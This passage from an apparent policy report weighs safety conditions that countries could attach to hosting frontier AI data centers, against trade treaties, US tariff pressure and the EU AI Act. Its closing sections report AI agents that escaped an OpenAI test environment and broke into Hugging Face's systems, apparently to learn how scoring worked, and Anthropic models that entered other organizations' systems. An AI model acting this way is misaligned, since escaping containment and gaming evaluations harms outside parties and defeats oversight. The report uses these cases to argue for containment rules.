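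OpenAI's Stargate UK is harder to interpret. OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced it in September 2025, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI paused it in April 2026. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* quotes the company as waiting for "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright in training data, a subject that has also divided Australia. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said in October that it was still exploring the project, and it had not taken up the chips it had lined up.

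Several people doubted OpenAI's stated reasons for the pause. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, said in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* that energy and copyright were real concerns but unlikely to be the only ones. He pointed to OpenAI's planned stock market listing and suggested that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable", given similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe. OpenAI was also cutting back in the United States, where a month earlier it had reportedly dropped an expansion at Abilene after talks stalled over financing and capacity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*.

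The paused Stargate UK project may not have amounted to much in the first place. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported in July that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. A Chinese account of the same Guardian investigation, IT之家's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), adds that £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment the government had advertised was hypothetical. Unnamed sources said officials had rushed the companies into a deal before President Trump's visit. A host should therefore be careful about treating the pause as proof either way of whether regulation drives investment away.

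### Fewer places to go

A company's alternatives get worse when other places turn data centers away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that legislators in several American states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, had proposed bills to block new data centers. Cities and counties were considering similar measures, and some members of Congress wanted a national moratorium. The researchers expected the broadest proposals to fail. But developers have kept American timelines short by choosing friendly states, and they have fewer to choose from each time a state blocks new data centers.

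Suppose such measures delayed the company's American alternative by a year. At 300 MW, V(next) would fall by about $1.6 billion, more than six times the cost of the compliance program. The host would gain that much bargaining room without changing anything at home.

War has a similar effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a long conflict in the Gulf that delays construction by a year and raises building costs and insurance premiums. In that scenario, the Emirates go from 3.5 percent ahead of the United States to 7.8 percent behind. Full power grids also limit where data centers can be built. Chen and colleagues project that data centers could use almost half of Ireland's electricity generation in 2030.

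The host may face the same opposition. In England, almost 45,000 people signed a petition against a data center in Leeds, according to Windows Central. A government under such pressure can more easily insist on conditions, because voters would not punish it for losing the project. But safety testing of AI models would do little for residents who object to noise, power bills or water use.

### The race to the bottom

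The main theoretical worry is a race to the bottom, in which hosts undercut one another. In a simple example, two countries have identical sites, and each government values the campus at 100 and the safety condition at 30. If both insist on the condition, the company picks one at random, and each country can expect (100 + 30) ÷ 2 = 65. If one country drops the condition, it gets the campus for certain and gains 100, while the other gets nothing. So each has a reason to drop it. When both do, each can expect only 50, which is worse than if both had kept the condition.

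The argument depends on the sites being nearly identical. If one site is worth $500 million more to the company and the condition costs $250 million, the other country gains nothing by dropping its own condition, because the company will still choose the better site. Countries are most likely to compete by dropping conditions when their sites have similar power, prices and waiting times, or when the conditions cost enough to cancel a better site's advantage. A government can also do this quietly, by keeping its rules on paper but no longer enforcing them.

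Tax competition costs governments revenue. Average corporate tax rates in rich countries have fallen since the 1980s, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum for large multinationals to limit the decline. India now offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than $500 million. They think the money would be better spent on faster approvals, partly because AI may change the economy so much that a promise lasting decades is unwise. They also warn of a race to the bottom if countries compete over how they tax AI agents.

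Hosts therefore already give companies far more than a compliance program costs. If a government gave the 300 MW campus $1 billion in tax relief and kept its safety condition, the company would still be about $750 million better off than with neither the relief nor the condition.

The evidence on environmental rules is more mixed. Economists studying other industries have generally found that strict rules cause factories to move mainly when compliance is expensive and the plant is easy to relocate. Data center companies do look for quick environmental permits. OpenAI's Abilene site got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and generating power on site can save a year or more. In such cases the company wants to save time, and weaker scrutiny may only be a side effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that shorter reviews can miss environmental risks.

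Some environmental rules add work without much delay. In Germany, data centers must reuse at least 10 percent of their heat from 2026 and 20 percent from 2028. Frontier Economics' *The choice of locations for data centres and AI* says this could deter operators, but it found grid connections to be a challenge in all three countries it studied, including Britain and the Netherlands, which have no identical rule. A safety condition that can be carried out during construction is more like the heat rule than a stalled permit.

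### Data embassies and the offer of less jurisdiction

Saudi Arabia has proposed to compete by giving up some of its legal authority. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would treat certain foreign computer systems as "data embassies", where operators would answer only to the law of their home countries and the Saudi state could not intrude. Public consultation on the draft ended in May 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*.

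The first data embassies held backups of government data. Estonia put its copies in Luxembourg so that they would survive a disaster at home, and Monaco later did the same. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the Emirates has made agreements with France and Italy. The Saudi draft would extend the idea to commercial AI.

A host that grants embassy status can hardly demand to test a tenant's model or inspect its logs, so c would be close to zero for the developer. American law would still apply to a US developer, but the host would add no requirements of its own.

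Lawyers told Computer Weekly that the draft law would give Saudi Arabia an advantage over countries unwilling to cede authority. Stephen Beard of the property firm Knight Frank was less sure, calling it "optically a fantastic move" but asking who decides the law in Saudi Arabia. He said developers look for a higher return because of such risks. The law's protection depends on the government's willingness to keep its promise not to interfere, and because of the obsolescing bargain, companies have reason to worry about that once their buildings are in place.

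Insurance allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of cost. In their long-war scenario for the Emirates, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume an annual premium of 1 percent of capital spending. For a $15 billion campus, that is $150 million, more than seven times the $20 million compliance program. Their short-war premium would still be $75 million. Saudi Arabia was not one of the ten countries they modeled, and its risks may differ. But a peaceful host with reliable courts can probably ask for reports and tests without losing to a data embassy, provided building there is not much slower.

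### The case that clear rules attract investment

Some people who want more data centers also want more, or at least clearer, regulation. After the Stargate UK pause, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes told Computer Weekly that AI needed "clarity, consistency and a coherent approach" and called for a British AI bill. OpenAI had also complained of uncertainty. A company can estimate the cost of a known duty more easily than the cost of a law that ministers keep postponing, and it may assume the worst about the postponed law.

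Strict rules can also attract customers. Frontier Economics reports that some see Germany's strict data protection as an advantage, although it may hold back AI products. A host could argue that hospitals, banks and governments would prefer a campus with audited security. On the Carnegie model's figures, about half a percent more revenue would cover the $20 million program at the 300 MW campus, but nobody has shown that customers would pay the extra amount.

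The argument has limits, because clarity does not help if the rule is expensive to follow. In March 2026 the British government took a position against open access to copyrighted works for AI training, and OpenAI paused its project a few weeks later. The company might have welcomed a firm rule allowing such training, but not a firm ban. Saudi Arabia's draft law also offers clarity, by promising to leave companies alone.

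Frontier Economics warns that countries that do little to attract data centers risk losing them to those that do more. A host with a safety condition can respond by being quick and predictable about everything else. It could publish the full text of the condition before companies bid for land, decide applications by a fixed date, and let the institute begin its security checks during construction. If the checks finish before the chips arrive, the company pays for staff and audits but loses no computing time.

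## Limits set by trade agreements and by the United States

Even a host with the legal power to set a safety condition, and a site good enough for the company to accept it, may not be free to act. Trade agreements restrict demands for software secrets, and investment treaties can make a government pay for changing its terms. The United States considers many foreign rules on its technology companies unfair and has threatened tariffs in response.

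### Whether testing a model means demanding its source code

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement whose members include Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. It kept most of an earlier treaty, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, after the United States withdrew in 2017. Article 14.17, which the nonprofit KEI reproduces, bars members from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. The article protects only software owned by a person or company from another member country.

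Source code is the text that programmers write. A frontier model consists mainly of weights, which nobody writes, together with ordinary code for training and running it. Testers who send the model questions and study its answers see no source code. Treating the weights as source code would stretch the ordinary meaning of the term, but a developer could argue that they deserve the same protection because they determine what the software does and contain its most valuable secrets. The CPTPP does not define source code, and negotiators finished the text in 2015, before the question arose.

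The specimen condition requires test results, evaluators' reports, logs and a version of the model without safeguards. None of these is source code. The risk would be greater if the host asked for everything in OpenAI's pilot program, which can include source code.

Article 14.17 also covers only "mass-market" software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Covington's *TPP holds major potential for digital services and commerce* (2015) notes that the agreement defines neither term. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is probably mass-market software, but an unreleased model is harder to describe that way. Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces another exception, for source-code terms in "commercially negotiated contracts". A contract for grid priority comes closer to this exception than a license does,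 because the company can decline the contract. Declining would also leave the developer free to use its model, so the contract might not be a condition on "use".

An American developer would have difficulty invoking the article anyway. The United States is not a member, so the developer would need a subsidiary in a member country, such as Canada, to own the software. Even then, the company could not sue for a breach itself. Article 28.22, in World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), bars members from creating a right under domestic law to sue another member, so another member's government would have to bring the case.

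### The stricter American rule and its exceptions

The United States has a stronger source-code rule in its Digital Trade Agreement with Japan, in force since 2020, and in its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Article 17 of the agreement with Japan is not limited to mass-market software, and it protects an algorithm "expressed in that source code". A draft agreement between South Korea and Singapore, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Under that definition, a developer could call the arithmetic inside a model an algorithm. But that arithmetic depends on the weights, which are separate from the source code, and testers who see only the model's answers do not get access to the weights or the source code.

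Article 17 also has an exception that lets regulators require source code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they protect it from unauthorized disclosure. A request to examine one named model before its release would probably qualify, but a standing duty to hand over all of a developer's code probably would not. If Japan wants to inspect code, its institute should issue a separate notice for each model, stating what it will examine and why.

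Article 14.17 of the CPTPP has no such exception for regulators, so a member that demanded source code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. One of these allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade restriction. The host country would struggle to show that it needed the code if it could answer the same question by testing the model's behavior.

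The security exception in both agreements is broader, because it lets a government take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. As under Britain's investment screening law, tests for dangerous capabilities fit this exception better than tests for consumer harms. *The Digital Decide* describes an even broader exception in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, whose members cannot challenge one another's security measures on where computers are located. *The Digital Decide* criticizes this exception because it lets each country decide whether its own measures are justified.

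### Rules on where computers stand

Article 14.13, quoted in Geist (2016), bars members from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in the member's territory as a condition of doing business there. A host condition does not impose such a requirement, because it applies only to developers that have chosen to use the site. The article matters more if a host tries to gain bargaining power by requiring developers to run their models locally before selling to local customers.

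Some security terms could conflict with the CPTPP's article on data flows. The article requires members to let companies send information across borders for their business, with an exception for legitimate public policy (reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law, *Selected provisions*, 2023). A cap on data leaving the campus would restrict such transfers. The host could defend the cap as protection against the theft of model weights, but the cap must be no stricter than that purpose requires.

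Governments have kept more freedom over their own data. The UK government's *UK Australia Free Trade Agreement FTA Chapter 14 Digital Trade* exempts information that a government holds, or that a company processes for it, from the rules on source code, data flows and computing location. Britain or Australia could therefore require a contractor to keep public health records on local machines without breaching the agreement.

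### When an investor could claim compensation

Investment treaties let some foreign investors take a government to arbitration without their own government's help. The risk is greatest when a government adds conditions after the investor has committed its money. In 2009 the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion from Germany after Hamburg's final permit for a coal power station limited how much river water it could use for cooling. Vattenfall argued that the limits were stricter than the city had led it to expect. The two sides settled, and Hamburg issued a less restrictive permit.

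If the host approves the 300 MW campus in 2027 and adds a model-testing condition in 2030, the owner might claim that the government has in effect taken its property. That claim would probably fail if the condition adds only the compliance program, whose lifetime cost is less than 1 percent of the campus's value. A claim that the change was unfair would be stronger, especially if officials had assured the owner that the rules would stay the same. An order that closed the campus for months would expose the government to much larger claims.

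In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a gasoline additive. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose is not normally an expropriation, unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. An investment minister who tells a hyperscaler that it will face "no further AI rules" could therefore leave the government owing compensation if it later requires testing.

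A host should publish its condition early and schedule later reviews to attract investors, and doing so also reduces these risks. The condition could say that the institute will reconsider the FLOP threshold and the testing method every two years, after consultation, and leave other terms unchanged until the license comes up for renewal. An investor would then find it hard to argue that it expected the 2027 tests to stay unchanged. But a clause letting the government change any term at any time would not protect the government from a claim that it had acted arbitrarily.

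One restriction in the CPTPP applies even when conditions are agreed early. The investment chapter generally forbids members from making an investor transfer technology or proprietary knowledge to someone in their territory, and this applies from the start of the investment. It also covers investors from outside the CPTPP, although they cannot enforce it themselves. The host could reduce the risk of a breach by testing the model on the developer's own machines and keeping no copy of the weights. The chapter also has exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect life or health.

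Whether a company can bring a claim depends on its home country and the host country. The free trade agreement between the United States and Australia does not provide for investor arbitration, and the United States and Britain have no investment treaty. An American company might try to claim through a subsidiary in a third country, but it would have to set up that structure early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and in 2015 a tribunal refused to hear its claim, calling it an abuse of process. Under the CPTPP, Australia's decisions on whether to approve a foreign investment are also exempt from arbitration, though the exemption may not cover a condition added later under another law.

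### Tariff threats and suspended agreements

American retaliation could affect a host more quickly than a treaty claim. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House warned that the United States would investigate taxes and regulations that discriminate against its companies and respond with tariffs (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Since then, the main dispute has been over digital services taxes, which countries charge on large technology companies' local revenue. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes one, and said the tariff would override trade deals, signed or not (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*).

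Trump has also targeted regulation. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported in July that he had announced an investigation of the European Union over fines on American technology companies. The announcement followed an €890 million fine on Google under EU competition rules for digital markets. Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants* quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as calling recent measures under those rules "de facto forced technology transfer". A developer could describe compulsory access to an unreleased model in the same words, although Greer was not talking about AI safety.

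Britain's experience shows how the United States can use technology cooperation as leverage. In September 2025 the two countries signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States suspended it that December. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025) reported that the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had demanded "substantial progress" on trade first. Talks resumed in February 2026, but РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the AI and quantum parts were not advancing. In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with talks on Britain's digital tax and online safety rules stalled.

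But Britain and the United States have continued to cooperate in other areas. In September their defense ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Britain has also kept its digital tax so far. El Balad's *الممثل التجاري الأمريكي : ترامب لا يمزح بشأن فرض رسوم 100% على بريطانيا* reported in August that Greer called the tariff threat serious but set no deadline, and that he pointed out that Canada had backed down over its own tax. According to the article, the British tax raises about £1 billion a year. A 100 percent tariff could cost Britain far more.

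Carrying out such a threat became harder in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration now relies more on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation. It opened investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in March 2026, and the Office of the US Trade Representative ruled against 14 economies on November 25 (USTR 2026). Hearings on the proposed tariffs begin in late January 2027, more than ten months after the investigations opened. A host might therefore have most of a year to negotiate before a new Section 301 tariff took effect, but the United States can suspend a non-binding technology agreement in a day.

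The November cases do not concern technology rules, but they target several possible hosts, including Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, though not Britain or Australia. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) says that 11 of the 14 economies could face higher rates if Washington judges consultations or their existing commitments unsatisfactory. A host already negotiating over such a rate might hesitate to start another dispute. Washington has also kept up its pressure over digital taxes. On November 26, LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the State Department opposed a proposed EU-wide digital levy.

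None of these threats was about safety testing, so they are only indirect evidence of how Washington would respond to a host condition. A condition that raises no revenue and applies equally to companies from every country would be easier to defend than a digital tax, but it could still face the complaint that it singles out Americans. Britain's tax applies only to companies with more than £500 million in global revenue from the services it covers. Most of those companies are American, and a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would also mainly affect American developers. The host should be able to explain why models above that threshold pose greater risks.

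### The accord as common ground

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It gives hosts a standard that Washington has publicly endorsed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments:

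1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

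*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not name a government auditor or set a common testing method. Desai (2026), whose company sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so a host negotiating with either company could not cite a promise it had made under the accord.

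A host could still ask a signatory to confirm in writing that the four commitments cover its work on the campus, and to share the external auditor's findings with the institute. The US government could hardly call the controls unreasonable, but it might object to making them compulsory, since Trump has described the accord as self-policing. However, the accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

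The table compares possible host conditions with what developers already accept in the United States.

| Host condition | Closest American commitment | What the host adds |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and an outside audit | White House accord | Legal force |
| Copy of the auditor's findings | Under the accord, the findings go to a board committee | A foreign government as a reader |
| Full incident report within 15 days | California's law | A second recipient and a wider list of incidents |
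| First notice within 24 hours | California, for imminent danger only; New York will allow 72 hours | Faster notice of most incidents |
| Testing before release | Voluntary federal scrutiny | Compulsory tests by a foreign institute |
| Security audit against SL3 | The accord sets no security level | A fixed standard, perhaps with costly changes |
| Delay or change to a worldwide release | None in the accord | Control over business outside the host country |

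The federal scrutiny in the table comes from a presidential order of June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. A host could accept the American results where they cover what it needs to know, and run only the missing tests. To see those results, it would need permission from the developer and possibly from the US government.

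The first three conditions in the table are the easiest to defend, because they mostly make existing work binding or require sharing it with one more reader. The host should put the more demanding conditions in a separate part of the license, so that it can suspend or renegotiate them without losing the rest. The host may also soon have a clearer American standard to refer to. According to Crowell & Moring, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

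## Regulating sales instead of sites

A government can also attach its safety demands to the sale of AI products instead of to the data center. A market-access rule is a duty that applies because a company sells or offers a product in a country, wherever it made the product. An imported car, for example, must have brakes that meet the local standard. The developer at the 300 MW campus would take on the duty by offering its model to local customers, even if it served them from Texas.

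### How the EU AI Act works

The main example in force is the European Union's AI Act. *Article 2* applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The provider has the same duties whether the model was trained in Texas or Paris.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a developer can place a model on the market through downloads, cloud services or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use the model. Building the model into a chatbot or app for EU users also counts. So does supplying it to another company that does any of these things, unless the developer has clearly prohibited distribution and use in the EU. The law firm Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write that prohibition into their contracts.

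The duties come in two levels. Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The higher threshold is a tenth of the one in the specimen condition, and a training run on the 300 MW campus could pass it in about two days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model before training ends.

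Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These basic duties have applied since August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. That duty also applies outside the EU, so a developer that sells in Paris may have to secure the weights it keeps at the 300 MW campus, whatever the host state requires.

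### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The EU AI Act's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect model weights and the infrastructure hosting them.

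The Commission may act on what it finds by requesting that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

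Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The text of the EU AI Act gives weaker support for this, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The AI Office also has few people for the work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

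The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data and details of their copyright compliance.

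The Commission then turned to AI agents that had broken into other organizations' computers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

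Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in mid-October that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. In November Virkkunen still described information requests as the first step, with formal investigations possible later. The early record shows that a sales rule can make developers answer questions, but not yet whether the Commission could get a model off the market.

### Six differences between a sales rule and a host condition

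The table compares the EU AI Act with the specimen condition for the 300 MW campus.

| Point | EU AI Act | Specimen host condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company that owes the duty | The developer | The operator, and any developer whose covered models use the site |
| Start of the duty | Mostly when the developer offers the model in the EU | Before a covered model's weights arrive on the site |
| Loss from leaving | EU sales | The site's advantage over the next best one, plus money sunk there |
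| Companies reached | Every developer that sells in the EU | Perhaps one or two at each campus |
| Unreleased models | Disputed for internal use; mostly excluded during research and testing | Covered if the developer trains or runs them on the site |
| Source of evidence | Documents, interviews and model access, with fines for refusal | Similar access, plus site visits, meters and the operator's records |

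The sales rule avoids the hardest problem of host conditions because it binds the developer without a flow-down clause. The developer owes the same duties even if it changes its landlord or cloud company, or moves to another continent. The rule also treats competitors alike, since all developers that sell in the EU must comply with the AI Act, whereas a developer that accepts a host's terms may worry that a rival at another site has avoided them.

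The host condition is stronger where physical control matters. If the license allows it, the host's officials can enter the campus and order its operator to disconnect a cluster, while an EU official can do neither at a data center in Texas.

The host condition can also take effect earlier than a duty that begins with the first sale. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Under a sales-based duty, a company could use a model for half a year before the duty applied.

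### Companies delay products more often than they leave

Supporters of sales rules often argue that no company can afford to abandon a market of about 450 million people. Five cases in which companies delayed or withheld AI products in Europe partly test that claim.

| Product | What the company did | Legal dispute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI blocked Italian users after an order from the privacy regulator | Data protection | Service returned after about four weeks, with new privacy notices and an age check |
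| Google Bard, 2023 | Google postponed the EU launch after questions from the Irish regulator | Data protection | Google launched it in July, about two months after the wider release |
| Meta AI, 2024 | Meta shelved the EU launch after the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts | Data protection | Meta launched a more limited version in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple kept it off iPhones and iPads in the EU | Competition rules for digital markets | It arrived about five months after the US release |
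| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | Meta refused to license them to people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation | Meta put a similar exclusion in its Llama 4 license in 2025 |

These disputes are indirect evidence, because none was about the AI Act's safety duties. Four of the five products eventually reached Europeans, which suggests that companies value the market. But each company could hold back one product while still selling the rest, so none had to choose between complying and leaving Europe altogether. Llama was also the cheapest to withhold, because Meta gave the weights away and lost little direct revenue by excluding Europeans.

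A developer can easily switch off a voice feature in one region, but it normally trains a model once for the whole world. The tests and documents it prepares for Brussels cover the same model it sells elsewhere, so compliance is cheaper than if every market needed its own version. Slaughter and May (2026) ask whether the Act will have a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules change companies' behavior outside Europe. This effect seems more likely for rules about safety testing than for rules about product features.

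Withholding a model also hurts the country that loses it. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that firms with weaker AI could lose business to foreign rivals, and that governments could fall behind attackers who use better systems. He expects most countries to depend on imported frontier models because they cannot build their own. A government that threatens to ban a model must therefore consider how long its own hospitals, companies and security services could do without it. Leicht considers freely downloadable models a poor substitute because they are usually a generation behind.

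### The position of a medium-sized country

Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year, with 20 percent of sales in the EU and 2 percent in a medium-sized country. If it keeps half its revenue after the cost of serving customers, it earns $4 billion a year from the EU and $400 million from the smaller country. A compliance program costing $20 million a year would be worth paying for in either market.

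A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion, which is less than four months of the developer's profit in the EU but three years of its profit in the smaller country. A developer that expected such a fine might stop selling in the smaller country, so a medium-sized country that copies the EU's fines could drive companies away. Fines based on local sales would be less likely to do this, although a company with very small local sales might ignore them.

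The smaller market could still be worth more to the developer than the site. At the 6 percent discount rate in the Carnegie model, $400 million a year for twelve years has a present value of about $3.4 billion, more than three times the $1.05 billion advantage of the host's site over the next best one in the earlier example. The sales figures are invented, and the campus owner may keep most of the site's advantage. But a host with many paying customers may get more leverage from access to its market than from the campus.

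Disputes over payments for news show how companies have treated markets of this size. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a law requiring platforms to pay publishers, then restored it about a week later when the government agreed to amendments. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine but stayed and signed deals with publishers. In Canada, Meta blocked news in August 2023 over a similar law, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Publishers in both countries got money from Google, whose search business depends more on news than Meta's social networks do.

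Canada also waited longer than the EU for Google's Bard chatbot, which reached the EU in July 2023 and Canada in February 2024. Italy had more success with OpenAI, but its regulator was applying EU-wide privacy law, and OpenAI had reason to fear that other European regulators would follow.

A medium-sized country can reduce the risk that developers withhold products from its market by asking only for copies of the documents they already prepare for the EU. It would get information quickly but have little say over which tests developers run.

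Requiring tests before local sale would have the same weakness as delaying a launch at the campus. A 30-day wait would postpone only about $67 million of sales in the smaller country, so the developer would probably accept the delay there and release the model on time everywhere else.

### The attack on Hugging Face began before any sale

A sales rule can miss incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Hardwareluxx, the attack began on July 9 during an OpenAI evaluation of how well models could exploit software weaknesses. An agent reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. Agents then entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to look for solutions to the test, although METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face reconstructed about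 17,600 actions.

ECO reports that two OpenAI models produced the more than 700 agents involved. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the "broadest confirmed role" was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If the other model was already on sale in the EU, the Commission has stronger grounds to ask about it.

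Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

A Commission official offered another interpretation in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers models still under test. Even if the official is right, the Commission could act only after an escape, and the rules would not require the developer to contain the test properly beforehand.

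The law is also unclear for models that a company has finished testing but uses only internally. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act applies once a company puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, unless the system serves only scientific research. Weil considers purely internal models generally exempt, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. Location matters again under Pistillo's main argument, because the Act refers to "own use in the Union". A developer might avoid the duty by keeping its internal systems outside the EU.

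### When a host condition would have applied

Suppose OpenAI had run the evaluation at the 300 MW campus, and both models had been above the specimen condition's threshold. OpenAI would have had to notify the institute within 24 hours of learning about the break-in. The institute could have asked the operator for network records and suspended both models at the site. But it probably would not have tested the research model beforehand, because the specimen's testing duty starts when a developer plans a release or general internal use.

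The host could fill that gap with a containment rule for dangerous tests. For example, it could require the operator to block all outgoing connections from the test machines except those on an approved list, and to log the blocked attempts. The flaw in OpenAI's package server shows that an approved connection can also become an escape route. But a second barrier controlled by another company would give someone outside the developer a chance to notice the traffic.

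If OpenAI had run the test in Texas after training the research model partly at the campus, the duty to report would still apply. But the logs and the people who understood them would be in the United States, so the host would depend heavily on OpenAI's account. If the model had never been at the campus, the host condition would not apply, even if OpenAI served all its released models from there. So a developer could avoid the condition by keeping its riskiest experiments at other sites.

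To report an incident promptly, a developer also has to notice it. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Before that review, neither a sales rule nor a host condition could have produced a useful report unless officials had their own access to the logs.

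### Duties that cover the whole company

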